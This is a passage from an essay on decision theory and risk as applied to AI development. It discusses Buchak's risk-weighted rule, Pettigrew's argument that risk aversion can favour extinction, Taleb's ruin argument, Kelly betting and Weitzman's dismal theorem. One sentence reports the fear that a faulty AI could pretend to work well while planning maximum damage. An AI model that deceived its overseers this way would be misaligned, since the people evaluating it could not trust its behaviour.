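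### Choosing on behalf of other people

If any reasonable attitude to risk were acceptable, Buchak's theory would let cautious people oppose AI and bold people support it. But in later work, Buchak argues that people should be cautious by default when they choose for others.

In one of Buchak's examples, which Mogensen recounts, someone must choose between heat and ice to treat an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves mild pain if the muscle is pulled and moderate pain if it is a spasm. Buchak thinks that someone who does not know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She concludes that people should follow the risk attitude of the person they are choosing for if they know it, and otherwise adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude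 that is still reasonable. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of future generations, so she argues for very cautious choices where they are the people most affected, as with climate change.

Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at giving the worse half of outcomes roughly five times the weight of the better half. At a ratio of five, r(½) = 1/6 and the 40/160 gamble is worth 60. The function r(p) = p² gives the worse half three times the weight.

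Pettigrew thinks this default is too strict. Taken literally, it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf if there were a one-in-a-million chance that they would reject it. It would also be hard to apply to groups. A reasonable person can be cautious enough to think that the dangers of nuclear power outweigh its benefits, but a government may still build power stations if the great majority disagree with that person. Pettigrew would instead combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give more weight to those of the more risk-averse. In his example, a mountaineer must decide for a roped party of eight, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure them all. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back even if five would want to continue and three would not.

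Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that many people will agree that the mountaineer should turn back, but they give a different reason for turning back. On their view, she has no right to expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, and why it is acceptable to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since losing the raffle harms nobody. Pettigrew's principle gives the right answer about the raffle only if he limits it to cases that involve harm.

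Either explanation would count against an AI company that exposed billions of people to a risk of death without asking them. But the explanation based on consent depends little on the width of the range. It would apply even if the gamble were favourable on average, and would no longer apply if the people affected had agreed. The default of risk avoidance does concern the width of the range, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find little principled support for it. They note that Buchak herself concedes that the default gives more weight to complaints about too much risk than to complaints about too little, and that its main support is its fit with intuitions about cases. Someone who wanted to treat the two kinds of complaint more evenly could use the average of all reasonable attitudes to risk.

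### A rule that can prefer extinction

Pettigrew shows that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can be a reason against protecting humanity from extinction, even though it sounds like a good reason to do so. This can happen if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate this with a civilisation that, if it survives, has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth +100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. Extinction counts as 0. The average value of survival is +40. With r(p) = p², the weight on the better outcome is 0.7², or 0.49, so survival is worth −100 plus 0.49 × 200, which is −2. The rule therefore ranks certain extinction above survival, even though survival would probably lead to utopia.

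Pettigrew's own model uses much smaller probabilities. He addresses it to longtermists, who hold that ensuring a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works to end humanity painlessly. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weights that follow from r(p) = p^1.5 if the donor does nothing.

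| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long futures each have a population of 10 billion for a billion years. Pettigrew makes the important assumption that the greatest pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He also accepts the longtermists' optimism and makes the happy long future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore raises expected value by about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

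The ranking reverses for donors with r(p) = p^k if k is above 1.5. They should give to the Quiet End Foundation, and even doing nothing is better than giving to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew calls this level of risk aversion moderate. A donor with k = 1.5 would value Sheila's 50% chance of seeing 100 species, and otherwise none, the same as seeing about 35 for certain. That donor would give the worse half of outcomes less than twice the weight of the better half, whereas Buchak's limit allows five times the weight.

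Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction is, and for donations with much larger or smaller effects. Including artificial minds that could be happy or miserable strengthens it, because the best and worst futures would contain more of them. It is less secure if the long happy future contains art, science and other goods that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With k = 1.5, multiplying the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5 makes the Happy Future Fund better again, but with k = 1.6, even multiplying it by 8 is not enough.

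The result is sensitive to the chance of the miserable future. With k = 1.5 and the rest of the model unchanged, the Happy Future Fund wins if that chance is below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability with anything like that precision.

It also depends heavily on using a power function for r, the only kind that Pettigrew tests. In the table, the long miserable future gets only one and a half times its original weight, but the long happy future loses more than 99% of its weight, so the preference for extinction comes mainly from neglecting a small chance of the best outcome. Another convex risk function, r(p) = p/2 + p²/2, gives a small chance of the best outcome half its normal weight. A donor who used it would value Sheila's gamble at 37.5 species, almost the same as before, and would give the same extra weight to the miserable future,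 but would strongly favour the Happy Future Fund. We cannot tell from people's choices between nature reserves which function is right for a chance of 1 in 100,000.

Pettigrew draws a further conclusion from his principle about choosing for others. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. If a donor should use a combination of these people's attitudes to risk that gives more weight to the cautious, even a donor who is not risk-averse may have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

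Pettigrew does not recommend that anybody do this. In the manuscript, he remains agnostic about what to conclude, and hopes that readers will think more carefully about risk but not change where they donate. When he published the argument in *The Monist* in 2024, he presented it as a challenge to longtermism. Many readers will reject one of the argument's premises because of its conclusion, and Buchak's rule is an obvious one to reject.

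Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another strange consequence of the rule. Suppose a second planet faces the same 70/30 gamble, and humanity has decided the gamble is not worth taking, so it will end itself sooner or later. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will develop the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Ending itself at once leaves the other planet's gamble in place, which is worth −2. Waiting gives a 15% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 35% chance of +100, which is worth −15.5. The rule therefore forbids waiting, even though waiting only adds an even chance of replacing the gamble with an outcome worth 0, which the rule ranks above the gamble. The independence axiom rules out preferences like these. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the case is enough reason to abandon Buchak's theory, but it is harder to defend than the preferences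 in Allais's lottery, because neither option here guarantees an outcome.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

Respecting future people's risk attitudes is difficult because present choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up to be risk-averse. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The first child's risk aversion would favour having waited, and the second child's love of risk would favour having gone ahead, so either choice is wrong by the risk attitude of the child who results.

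Judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen is a natural solution, but it can favour the worse option. Suppose a family is choosing between the city and the suburbs, and their child will face the same gamble in either place. The child would become risk-seeking in the city and risk-averse in the suburbs. Because the gamble looks better to a risk-seeker, this solution favours the city even if life there is slightly worse whichever way the gamble turns out. Slower and faster AI development would also lead to different people being born, perhaps with different temperaments, so the attitudes to respect would depend on which is chosen.

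Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a deeper problem in combining many people's prospects. One can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply Buchak's rule to the totals, or apply the rule to each person's prospects and then add up the results. Changing the order can reverse the decision under Buchak's rule, whereas it makes no difference under expected utility as long as everyone agrees on the probabilities and the same people exist in every outcome.

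His 2022 working paper gives a simple case. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and a fair coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so judged by the total alone, the toss is worthwhile and carries no risk. But each person faces an even chance of 11 or 0. With r(p) = p², that chance is worth 2.75 to each of them, less than the 5 they already have, so both would refuse.

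Mogensen argues that anyone who cares about respecting people's risk attitudes should respect this refusal. Buchak proposed her default to make choices justifiable to each person affected. Pettigrew's calculation uses totals, so that justification does not support it. A strict utilitarian cannot switch to individual prospects either, because that means turning down a guaranteed increase in total welfare.

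Pettigrew answers that the chooser needs to justify only the risk function to other people, because utilities and probabilities may already be settled on other grounds. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because if both people prefer one option, it is little comfort to them that the chooser picked the other using a risk function they share.

Looking at individual prospects also fails when people might never exist. Mogensen argues that someone who exists in only some outcomes has no welfare level in the others, so their overall prospects are undefined. Counting non-existence as zero welfare would solve the problem, but he doesn't find it credible that people who never exist have a welfare level at all. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future. He also tries grouping the outcomes by which population exists and applying the rule within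 each group before comparing the groups. But in one example, merely adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the value of a gamble from about 6.7 to 4.6.

These objections do not apply to people alive today, who exist whether or not AI development slows down. An argument for caution based on respect for their attitudes still makes sense, although it concerns billions of lives instead of the trillions in longtermist calculations. The objections undermine only the claim that respect for future people requires risk avoidance, so someone can still be risk-avoidant for their own reasons.

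### Other ways to avoid a terrible future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that even a donor who accepted Pettigrew's ranking could, instead of hastening extinction, work directly against the causes of a long miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from such a future to happy or middling ones than to extinction. People are also far more likely to cooperate with this work than with hastening extinction.

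Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that humanity probably wouldn't go extinct peacefully, because too many people want children for everyone to agree to have none. Anyone trying to end humanity would therefore need violent or dangerous means, and they mention rushing towards advanced AI, climate catastrophe and war. All of these could leave survivors in a worse world, and an AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. In either case, someone who acted mainly to avoid a miserable future would have made one more likely.

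This is a strong reply to the practical proposal, but it does not address the comparison of values. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. Anyone who finds that ranking unacceptable still has to reject Buchak's rule, the risk function, or the assumptions about what the futures are worth.

### Which outcomes are the worst

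Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour caution about AI or count against it, depending on what those outcomes are. Suppose that without AI there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of a lasting tyranny worth −100. AI would make the tyranny impossible, but it would bring a 60% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 40% chance of +100. The average is +40 either way. With r(p) = p², the future without AI is worth −2 and the future with AI is worth 16, so the rule favours AI despite the 60% chance of extinction. If instead AI risked the tyranny and caution risked extinction, the same numbers would favour caution by the same margin.

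Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, applies Buchak's rule to charitable spending and reaches a very different conclusion from Pettigrew's. With moderate risk aversion, projects to prevent existential catastrophe remain the most cost-effective option if their effects last for 10,000 to 100,000 years. Duffy treats the figures as provisional because many of the inputs are guesses. The bad states of the world in the report combine the suffering of hens and shrimps with the loss of humanity's future in an existential catastrophe, but they do not include a long future of human misery. Preventing extinction looks good in this model because the loss of the future is among the worst things it includes, but it can look bad if survival might lead to something worse.

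Duffy also separates concern about the worst states of the world from a dislike of spending money without making a difference. Someone with this second attitude ranks the possible results of the spending itself from worst to best, and gives extra weight to the chances of achieving nothing or doing harm. A project with a high expected value but a substantial chance of backfiring then goes from the best option to worse than doing nothing. At moderate levels of this aversion, even the safer projects lose their appeal. Someone could therefore be very worried about catastrophe and still decide against campaigning for slower AI development, because the campaign would probably change nothing.

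In a true mean-preserving spread, the worst outcomes are always at least as bad as the ones they replace, so anyone who has a convex risk function and values each additional unit equally will count the spread against AI. A forecast that AI raises the chances of both utopia and extinction does not show that AI produces such a spread. If the world without AI could end in a lasting tyranny worse than extinction, and AI made that tyranny less likely, AI could make both utopia and extinction more likely while improving the worst part of the range.

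## The argument from losses that cannot be undone

A country can recover from a depression or a war, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Some writers think that whether recovery is possible matters more than the size or probability of the loss. They call an irrecoverable loss "ruin", a term from gambling and insurance.

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, with the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it spreads instead of staying local, without near-certainty that the action is safe. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it. For other risks, they accept ordinary cost-benefit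 analysis. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because the damage from an accident stays local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably.

### How small risks add up

Taleb and colleagues describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point that a process can reach but never leave. A gambler's fortune may rise and fall for years, but once it reaches zero the gambler cannot place another bet. Over a long enough series of bets, whether the fortune ever reaches zero matters most.

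If each exposure to a risk has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives the following values.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That follows only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the risk from each one does not shrink too quickly. If the first exposure has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2%, however many exposures there are.

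Whether small risks from AI add up in this way depends on what counts as an exposure. If humanity builds a superhuman AI once and is afterwards either extinct or safe, that is one exposure, and a 1-in-10,000 risk stays at 1 in 10,000. If every release of a more capable model is a new exposure, a hundred releases with a 1-in-1,000 risk each give a 9.5% chance of ruin. The second description fits an industry in which several companies keep releasing new models, at least until one of them makes the later ones safer.

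Taleb and colleagues think it is a mistake to defend a risk as a one-off, because the same reasoning will make the next risk look reasonable too. This is a good objection to judging each release separately. It does not show that a single risk is unacceptable, because people can decide in advance how much total risk to accept and when to stop, as Jones's planner does.

### What Taleb has said about AI

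The principle seems to fit at least some of the dangers of AI. Copies of one model can run in millions of places at once, so a flaw in it would not stay local, and a permanent loss of human control would be irreversible. Most other harms from AI, such as bad advice or lost jobs, are recoverable, so under the principle cost-benefit analysis would be enough for them.

Taleb himself did not apply this argument to AI when asked about it in 2023. The week several people signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI development, the hosts of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast asked him whether computers that wipe out all life were a tail risk. "I don't think so," he answered, according to *Transcript Nassim Taleb on What Everyone Gets Wrong About Being Antifragile*. He described AI as a statistical device with the usual shortcomings. He said it was not running anything consequential, such as traffic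 lights, and he saw nothing spreading through society as a pandemic does. He added that the question would be worth discussing once AI did run such things.

Taleb's later remarks have been about investment. In February 2026, he predicted bankruptcies among software companies and warned of a large fall in share prices (Kniazhevich, 2026, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*). In October 2026, he criticised naive investors who buy shares in any company connected with AI, saying that the pioneers of a new technology rarely end up with the profits, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026).

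Part of his 2023 answer is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper. Taleb and colleagues argue there that the absence of harm so far is no reason to dismiss a risk of ruin, since the evidence would arrive too late to be useful. By that standard, the fact that nothing was visibly spreading in 2023 is not reassuring. His other reason, that AI controlled nothing important, is better, because a system with no means of causing ruin poses no risk of it. But that was a claim about the AI of 2023, and it weakens as people put AI in charge of more things.

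### The average player and the typical player

Repeated gambles can also ruin nearly everyone who takes them while making the group richer on average. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with a coin game in his blog post *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). A player starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount, double or nothing, on one coin flip a day. The player guesses correctly 75% of the time, so each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average.

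Betting everything every day gives the highest average wealth, which after five days is $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or $7,594. But one wrong guess loses everything, so the player has a 76% chance of ruin within those five days. If a thousand people played this way, about 237 of them would have $32,000 each and the other 763 would have nothing. After 50 days, the average would be about $638 billion, but only about one player in 1.8 million would have any money left.

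A process is ergodic if the average over many players at one time equals one player's average over a long run. The coin game is not ergodic, because the average over many players rises by 50% a day, while any one player who keeps betting everything will eventually go broke.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much a single player should bet to make their money grow fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet, the best share to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. In Alexander's game that is 75% minus 25%, so the player should bet half their money each time.

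| Share of money bet each day | Daily growth of the average over many players | Long-run daily growth for one player |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | ruin |

A player who bets half their money each day for five days ends with $3,052 on average, compared with $7,594 from betting everything. But the median result from betting half is $2,531 instead of zero, and the player always has something left to bet after a loss. Large bets can be disastrous in the long run even without an absorbing barrier. Players who bet 90% also keep something after every loss, yet over time they lose nearly all their money in a game that favours them.

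### Who should follow Kelly's rule

The physicist Ole Peters has built an approach called ergodicity economics on the difference between these two averages. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he discusses a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across a large group rises by 5% with each toss. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything. Peters thinks economists are wrong to average over parallel versions of a person who lives through only one sequence of events. On his account, people who refuse such gambles may simply want their wealth to grow over time, so economists need not assume they have a psychological dislike of risk.

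Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that expected-utility theory does not assume ergodicity. It is a theory of a single choice between possible results, which need not be typical of a long run. They also object that Peters gives too much weight to long-run growth and too little to what individuals prefer. Long-run growth can be a bad guide to a short-term decision, because maximising it can mean choosing a large certain loss over a nearly certain gain with a negligible chance of an even larger loss.

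Suppose someone with $100,000 must either lose $99,000 for certain or take a gamble that almost always wins $50,000 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Anyone who repeated the gamble forever would eventually lose everything, so its long-run growth rate is worse than that of any partial loss. Choosing by growth rate alone therefore means accepting the $99,000 loss, which hardly anyone would do if they faced the decision only once.

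The economist Paul Samuelson raised an older objection to Kelly's rule. In a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up with more money than someone who stakes a different share. Samuelson accepted this but denied that everyone should therefore follow the rule. Someone who stakes a different share may usually end up slightly behind and occasionally far ahead, and whether they should accept that depends on how much they value the extra money. Kelly's rule is best only for someone with logarithmic utility. Commenters on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten made the same point, and added that a player who valued every dollar equally should bet everything each time.

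The best bet depends heavily on γ. In Alexander's game, a player should stake 80% each day if γ = 0.5, 50% if γ = 1, and 27% if γ = 2. These shares are the same whether the game lasts one day or a thousand. With γ = 0, the player should stake everything and accept the 76% chance of ruin after five days. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to do this in a similar gamble.

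Samuelson's objection seems right. A high average can conceal how badly the typical player does, but someone who knows all the probabilities and still values every dollar equally has not made a mathematical mistake. To persuade that person to bet less, a critic has to argue that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which is the argument from diminishing returns again.

### Betting the world

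Alexander wrote his post in reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI with the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson thinks those activists made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power. He considers science and technology excellent bets, because society mostly recovers from the failures. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but the world is much better off for having invented fuels and medicines.

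He thinks AI is different because everything is at stake, writing that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%". If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people will die in accidents and everyone else will live in safety and abundance. If they try ten technologies like AI with the same odds, they have one chance in 1,024 of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone will die.

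The even odds are an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI. If each of the ten technologies had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving them all. The example shows that a record of successful small bets is no reason to stake everything, but the case against a particular technology still depends on its probability of disaster.

Alexander thinks people should sometimes take such a bet. He says the first vaccination had a minute chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone, and that he would find it depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI. But under Kelly's rule, if there is any chance of losing, the best stake is below 100%, and a player who can only bet everything or nothing should bet nothing. Taken literally, the rule would have prohibited the first vaccination. Alexander therefore needs a threshold for acceptable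 risk, which Kelly's rule does not supply.

A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post thought Kelly's rule supported AI research, because AI consists of many separate projects and people can start with small bets, then increase them if the results are good or reduce them if something goes wrong. This advice is sensible for failures that people can notice and survive. But Alexander fears that a faulty AI would pretend to work well while it planned to do as much damage as possible, so the early results might look good until the disaster.

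Taking smaller steps does not necessarily make the bet smaller. If developers divide a 10% chance of extinction into ten steps with a 1% chance each, the total is still about 9.6% unless they learn something that makes the later steps safer. To bet only half the world, they would have to ensure that a failure left the other half intact. For systemic risks in general, Taleb and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, using boundaries and separations that stop a shock from spreading. For AI, that might mean limiting how many essential services depend on one model. It is unclear whether any such barrier would stop an AI that was trying to get past it.

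Another commenter argued that refusing to develop AI is the real 100% bet, since research can proceed gradually while a refusal is absolute and makes sense only for someone certain the critics are right. But people do not need certainty to avoid a risk, and they can usually reverse a refusal later. A society that waits ten years can still build AI afterward, if it survives the wait and a less careful developer has not gone ahead in the meantime.

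### If ruin costs infinitely much

Taleb and colleagues have a separate premise that would rule out even a single small risk of ruin, which the claim that small risks accumulate does not do by itself. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its total harm is infinite, and infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They say potential gains are necessarily finite, so no gain could make up for even the smallest chance of ruin.

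This premise would prohibit many activities. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider, the German chemist Otto Rössler sued, arguing that the collider might create a small black hole and destroy the Earth. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, in Philosophy Now, points out that most physicists called this extremely unlikely but none called it impossible. If losing the Earth is infinitely bad, even that extremely small probability would be reason enough to prohibit the collider.

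The more serious problem is that every option may carry some chance of ruin. A world without advanced AI could still suffer a pandemic or a nuclear war that nobody survived. If every option has an infinite expected loss, then an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is no better than one with an even chance. A premise meant to justify extreme caution therefore gives no reason to prefer the safer of two dangerous options.

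They could avoid this result by choosing whichever option has the lowest probability of ruin, and considering everything else only to break ties. That rule gives an answer, but it is very demanding. People would have to accept permanent poverty to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Under this rule, they would also have to develop AI if it reduced the total risk from other causes by slightly more than it added.

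Taleb and colleagues respond to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by limiting what counts as a risk of ruin. Crossing the road does not count, because a death there would not spread to other people. They also treat the ordinary variations of nature as having practically no chance of causing ruin, because the Earth has survived trillions of them over three billion years. This record is weaker evidence than it appears, since nobody would be here to count the variations if one had ended life. Treating a tiny probability as zero also abandons the claim that any probability of ruin above zero is too high.

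Rupert Read defends the principle further in his own paper, *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Staying at home forever to avoid traffic would also be dangerous, for example through lack of exercise, so he says people should consider what is safer on balance. He denies that this turns precaution back into cost-benefit analysis, because people have to make most such judgements using values and rules of thumb. He also argues, drawing on Wittgenstein, that people need not take every bizarre threat seriously, because all inquiry has to take some things for granted. These replies are reasonable for everyday life, but deciding what is safer on balance means comparing degrees of danger, which is impossible if all chances of ruin are equally and infinitely bad.

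The claim that losses can be infinite but gains must be finite is also doubtful. If humanity would otherwise last forever, a permanent improvement in people's lives adds up to an infinite gain by the same method. If humanity would eventually die out anyway, extinction now destroys only a finite future. A chooser who discounts the future, as Jones's planner does, also counts the loss from extinction as finite.

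### A large but finite cost

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), writing about AI, proposes a more moderate rule. The more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, someone who ignored only risks that caused less than one expected death could ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone in a town of 8,000 would die. They could ignore a risk of all eight billion people dying only if its probability was below one in eight billion. Under this rule, people can compare options that all have some risk, but a 1% chance of extinction from AI is still far too large to dismiss.

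Treating ruin as a finite loss also explains why it matters to people who care only about averages. Suppose the casino in Alexander's game limits each bet to $1,000 and the game lasts for 100 days. A player who stakes $1,000 on the first day gains $250 more on average that day than a player who stakes half as much. But the first player also has a 25% chance of missing the other 99 days, which could bring average winnings of up to $49,500, so even someone who valued every dollar equally should keep some money back.

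The player in this case does not need to dislike risk, because the lost opportunities are part of the average. The future lost to extinction is also part of the average. A forecast that counts only the people who would die, and not what their descendants might have done, may understate the loss, and correcting it would lower the average outcome of AI. That would be a good reason for caution, but it would come from a worse average, not a wider range. If the forecast already includes the whole lost future and the average is still unchanged, the permanence of extinction is already in the calculation. Counting it again requires a further reason, such as diminishing returns or Buchak's extra weight on the worst outcomes.

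### Ruin and spread are different things

Taleb and colleagues also argue that greater uncertainty thickens both tails of a distribution, and that the thicker left tail raises the probability of ruin whatever happens in the right tail. By this argument, people who distrust the forecasts should be more careful. Read says the same about climate change, where unreliable models mean that the outcome could be better or much worse than expected.

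Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that ruin means falling below 0. The chance of ruin is about 1 in 3.5 million. Widening the curve by a quarter raises the chance to about 1 in 32,000, which is over a hundred times higher but still small. With a common fat-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an equal widening raises the chance from 0.8% to 1.4%. The chance less than doubles, but the absolute increase is far larger than with the bell curve. Taleb and colleagues emphasise that uncertainty matters most where the tails are fat.

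In this example, widening the range increases the chance of ruin because it stretches the whole curve, including the part nearest to zero. Other ways of widening the range don't increase that chance. The 40/160 gamble and the gamble that pays either 0 or 136 have almost the same average and variance, but only the second can cause ruin. Someone whose sole concern is ruin should therefore reject only the second.

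A gamble can also have a small variance and still risk ruin. A gamble with a 1% chance of 0 and a 99% chance of 101 has an average of about 100 and a variance of only about 100, compared with 3,600 for the 40/160 gamble. Ranking the two by variance would therefore make the one with the greater chance of ruin look much safer. An AI policy that made incomes far more unpredictable without threatening anyone's survival would resemble the 40/160 gamble, while a policy that gave everyone a comfortable life but carried a 1% risk of extinction would resemble the 0/101 gamble.

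A wide range of outcomes can become ruinous, even if each outcome is recoverable, when people repeatedly stake everything they have. Someone who did this with the 40/160 gamble would lose 36% of their wealth with each pair of one win and one loss, and would eventually have almost nothing. Limiting how much is at stake each time, or stopping after a few rounds, prevents this.

Widening the range can reduce the chance of ruin. Suppose any outcome scored below 50 is ruinous and the cautious course is certain to lead to 40. An equal chance of 20 or 60 has the same average but cuts the probability of ruin from 100% to 50%. A person who thought humanity was heading for extinction without AI could therefore accept everything Taleb and colleagues say about ruin and still prefer the wider range.

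## The argument that the downside is larger than the upside

Many people who worry about AI think it could do much more harm at worst than good at best. If they are right, and the average outcome is still unchanged, the loss must be less likely than the gain. A loss of 90 balances a gain of 10 only if the gain is nine times as likely. A larger downside can therefore count against AI either by making an unchanged average harder to believe, or by mattering to someone who especially dislikes gambles whose most extreme outcomes are bad.

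### Why the downside might be larger

People often conflate three claims about the size of the downside. The first is that good outcomes stop getting much better as they grow in scale, while bad outcomes keep getting worse. Once everyone is happy and free, a civilisation a million times larger might be hardly any better, but a million times as many people in agony would be a million times as bad. The second is that the worst suffering is worse than the best happiness is good, so an hour of the greatest joy would not make up for an hour of torture. The third is that extinction would lose the whole future, which might contain far more people than are alive now.

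Only the claim about levelling off makes the downside unlimited while the upside stays limited. If the worst hour is ten times as bad as the best hour is good, the downside is ten times as large as the upside, but still finite if resources are finite. The loss from extinction equals the value of the future that would otherwise have existed, so it can be infinite only if that future would have been infinitely good, in which case the upside is unlimited too.

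### Gambles with the same mean and variance

Two gambles can have the same mean and variance even though the most extreme outcomes are bad in one and good in the other.

| | 10% chance of 10, 90% chance of 110 | 90% chance of 90, 10% chance of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 900 | 900 |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | 86.5 | 97 |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | 55 | 95 |

Both gambles have a mean of 100, so every risk-averse chooser would prefer a guaranteed 100 to either of them. But a chooser with γ = 2 would give up 45 units to avoid the gamble with the rare disaster and only 5 to avoid the one with the rare triumph.

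The economists Menezes, Geiss and Tressler named this attitude downside risk aversion in 1980. By their definition, downside risk increases when spread moves from the upper part of a distribution to the lower part while the mean and variance stay the same. Keenan and Snow (2023) compare it with ordinary risk aversion, which requires a concave utility function, one with a negative second derivative. Someone is averse to downside risk if their utility function's third derivative is positive, so that the curve bends less as outcomes improve. Such a person would rather face an unavoidable coin toss in good times than in bad.

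Every utility function in the γ family has this property when γ is above 0, so anyone who accepts Jones's version of the argument from diminishing returns is already averse to downside risk. But someone can be cautious without being averse to downside risk. A quadratic utility function, which bends equally everywhere, gives the two gambles the same value. So does Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², which values each at 91 if every unit is worth the same. Although that risk function gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, it penalises any gamble exactly as much as its mirror image.

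Nine times out of ten, the gamble with the rare disaster turns out slightly better than a guaranteed 100. If AI resembles this gamble, things will most likely go well and the people who urged caution will look foolish, even if they were right about the odds.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known formal argument about an unlimited downside comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up now to have one more unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrous. The answer depends on average marginal utility, which is the value of an extra unit in each possible future, weighted by probability. An extra unit is worth most in futures where people have almost nothing.

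Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve centred on today's level, with a standard deviation of s. Leaving aside any discount for time, average marginal utility is then

exp(½γ²s²).

This is finite for any known s. But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Weitzman starts with a prior that favours no particular scale, on the grounds that the choice of unit should not affect a decision. After any finite amount of evidence, the probability of large values of s is small, but it falls only as a power of s. Averaging over all possible values of s turns the bell curve into Student's t distribution, which has fat tails.

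The following figures illustrate what happens when γ = 2 and the likelihood of s falls with its tenth power.

| s | Average marginal utility if s were known | Likelihood relative to s = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 66 million | 1 in 59,049 | 1,112 |
| 4 | 79 trillion | 1 in 1,048,576 | 75 million |

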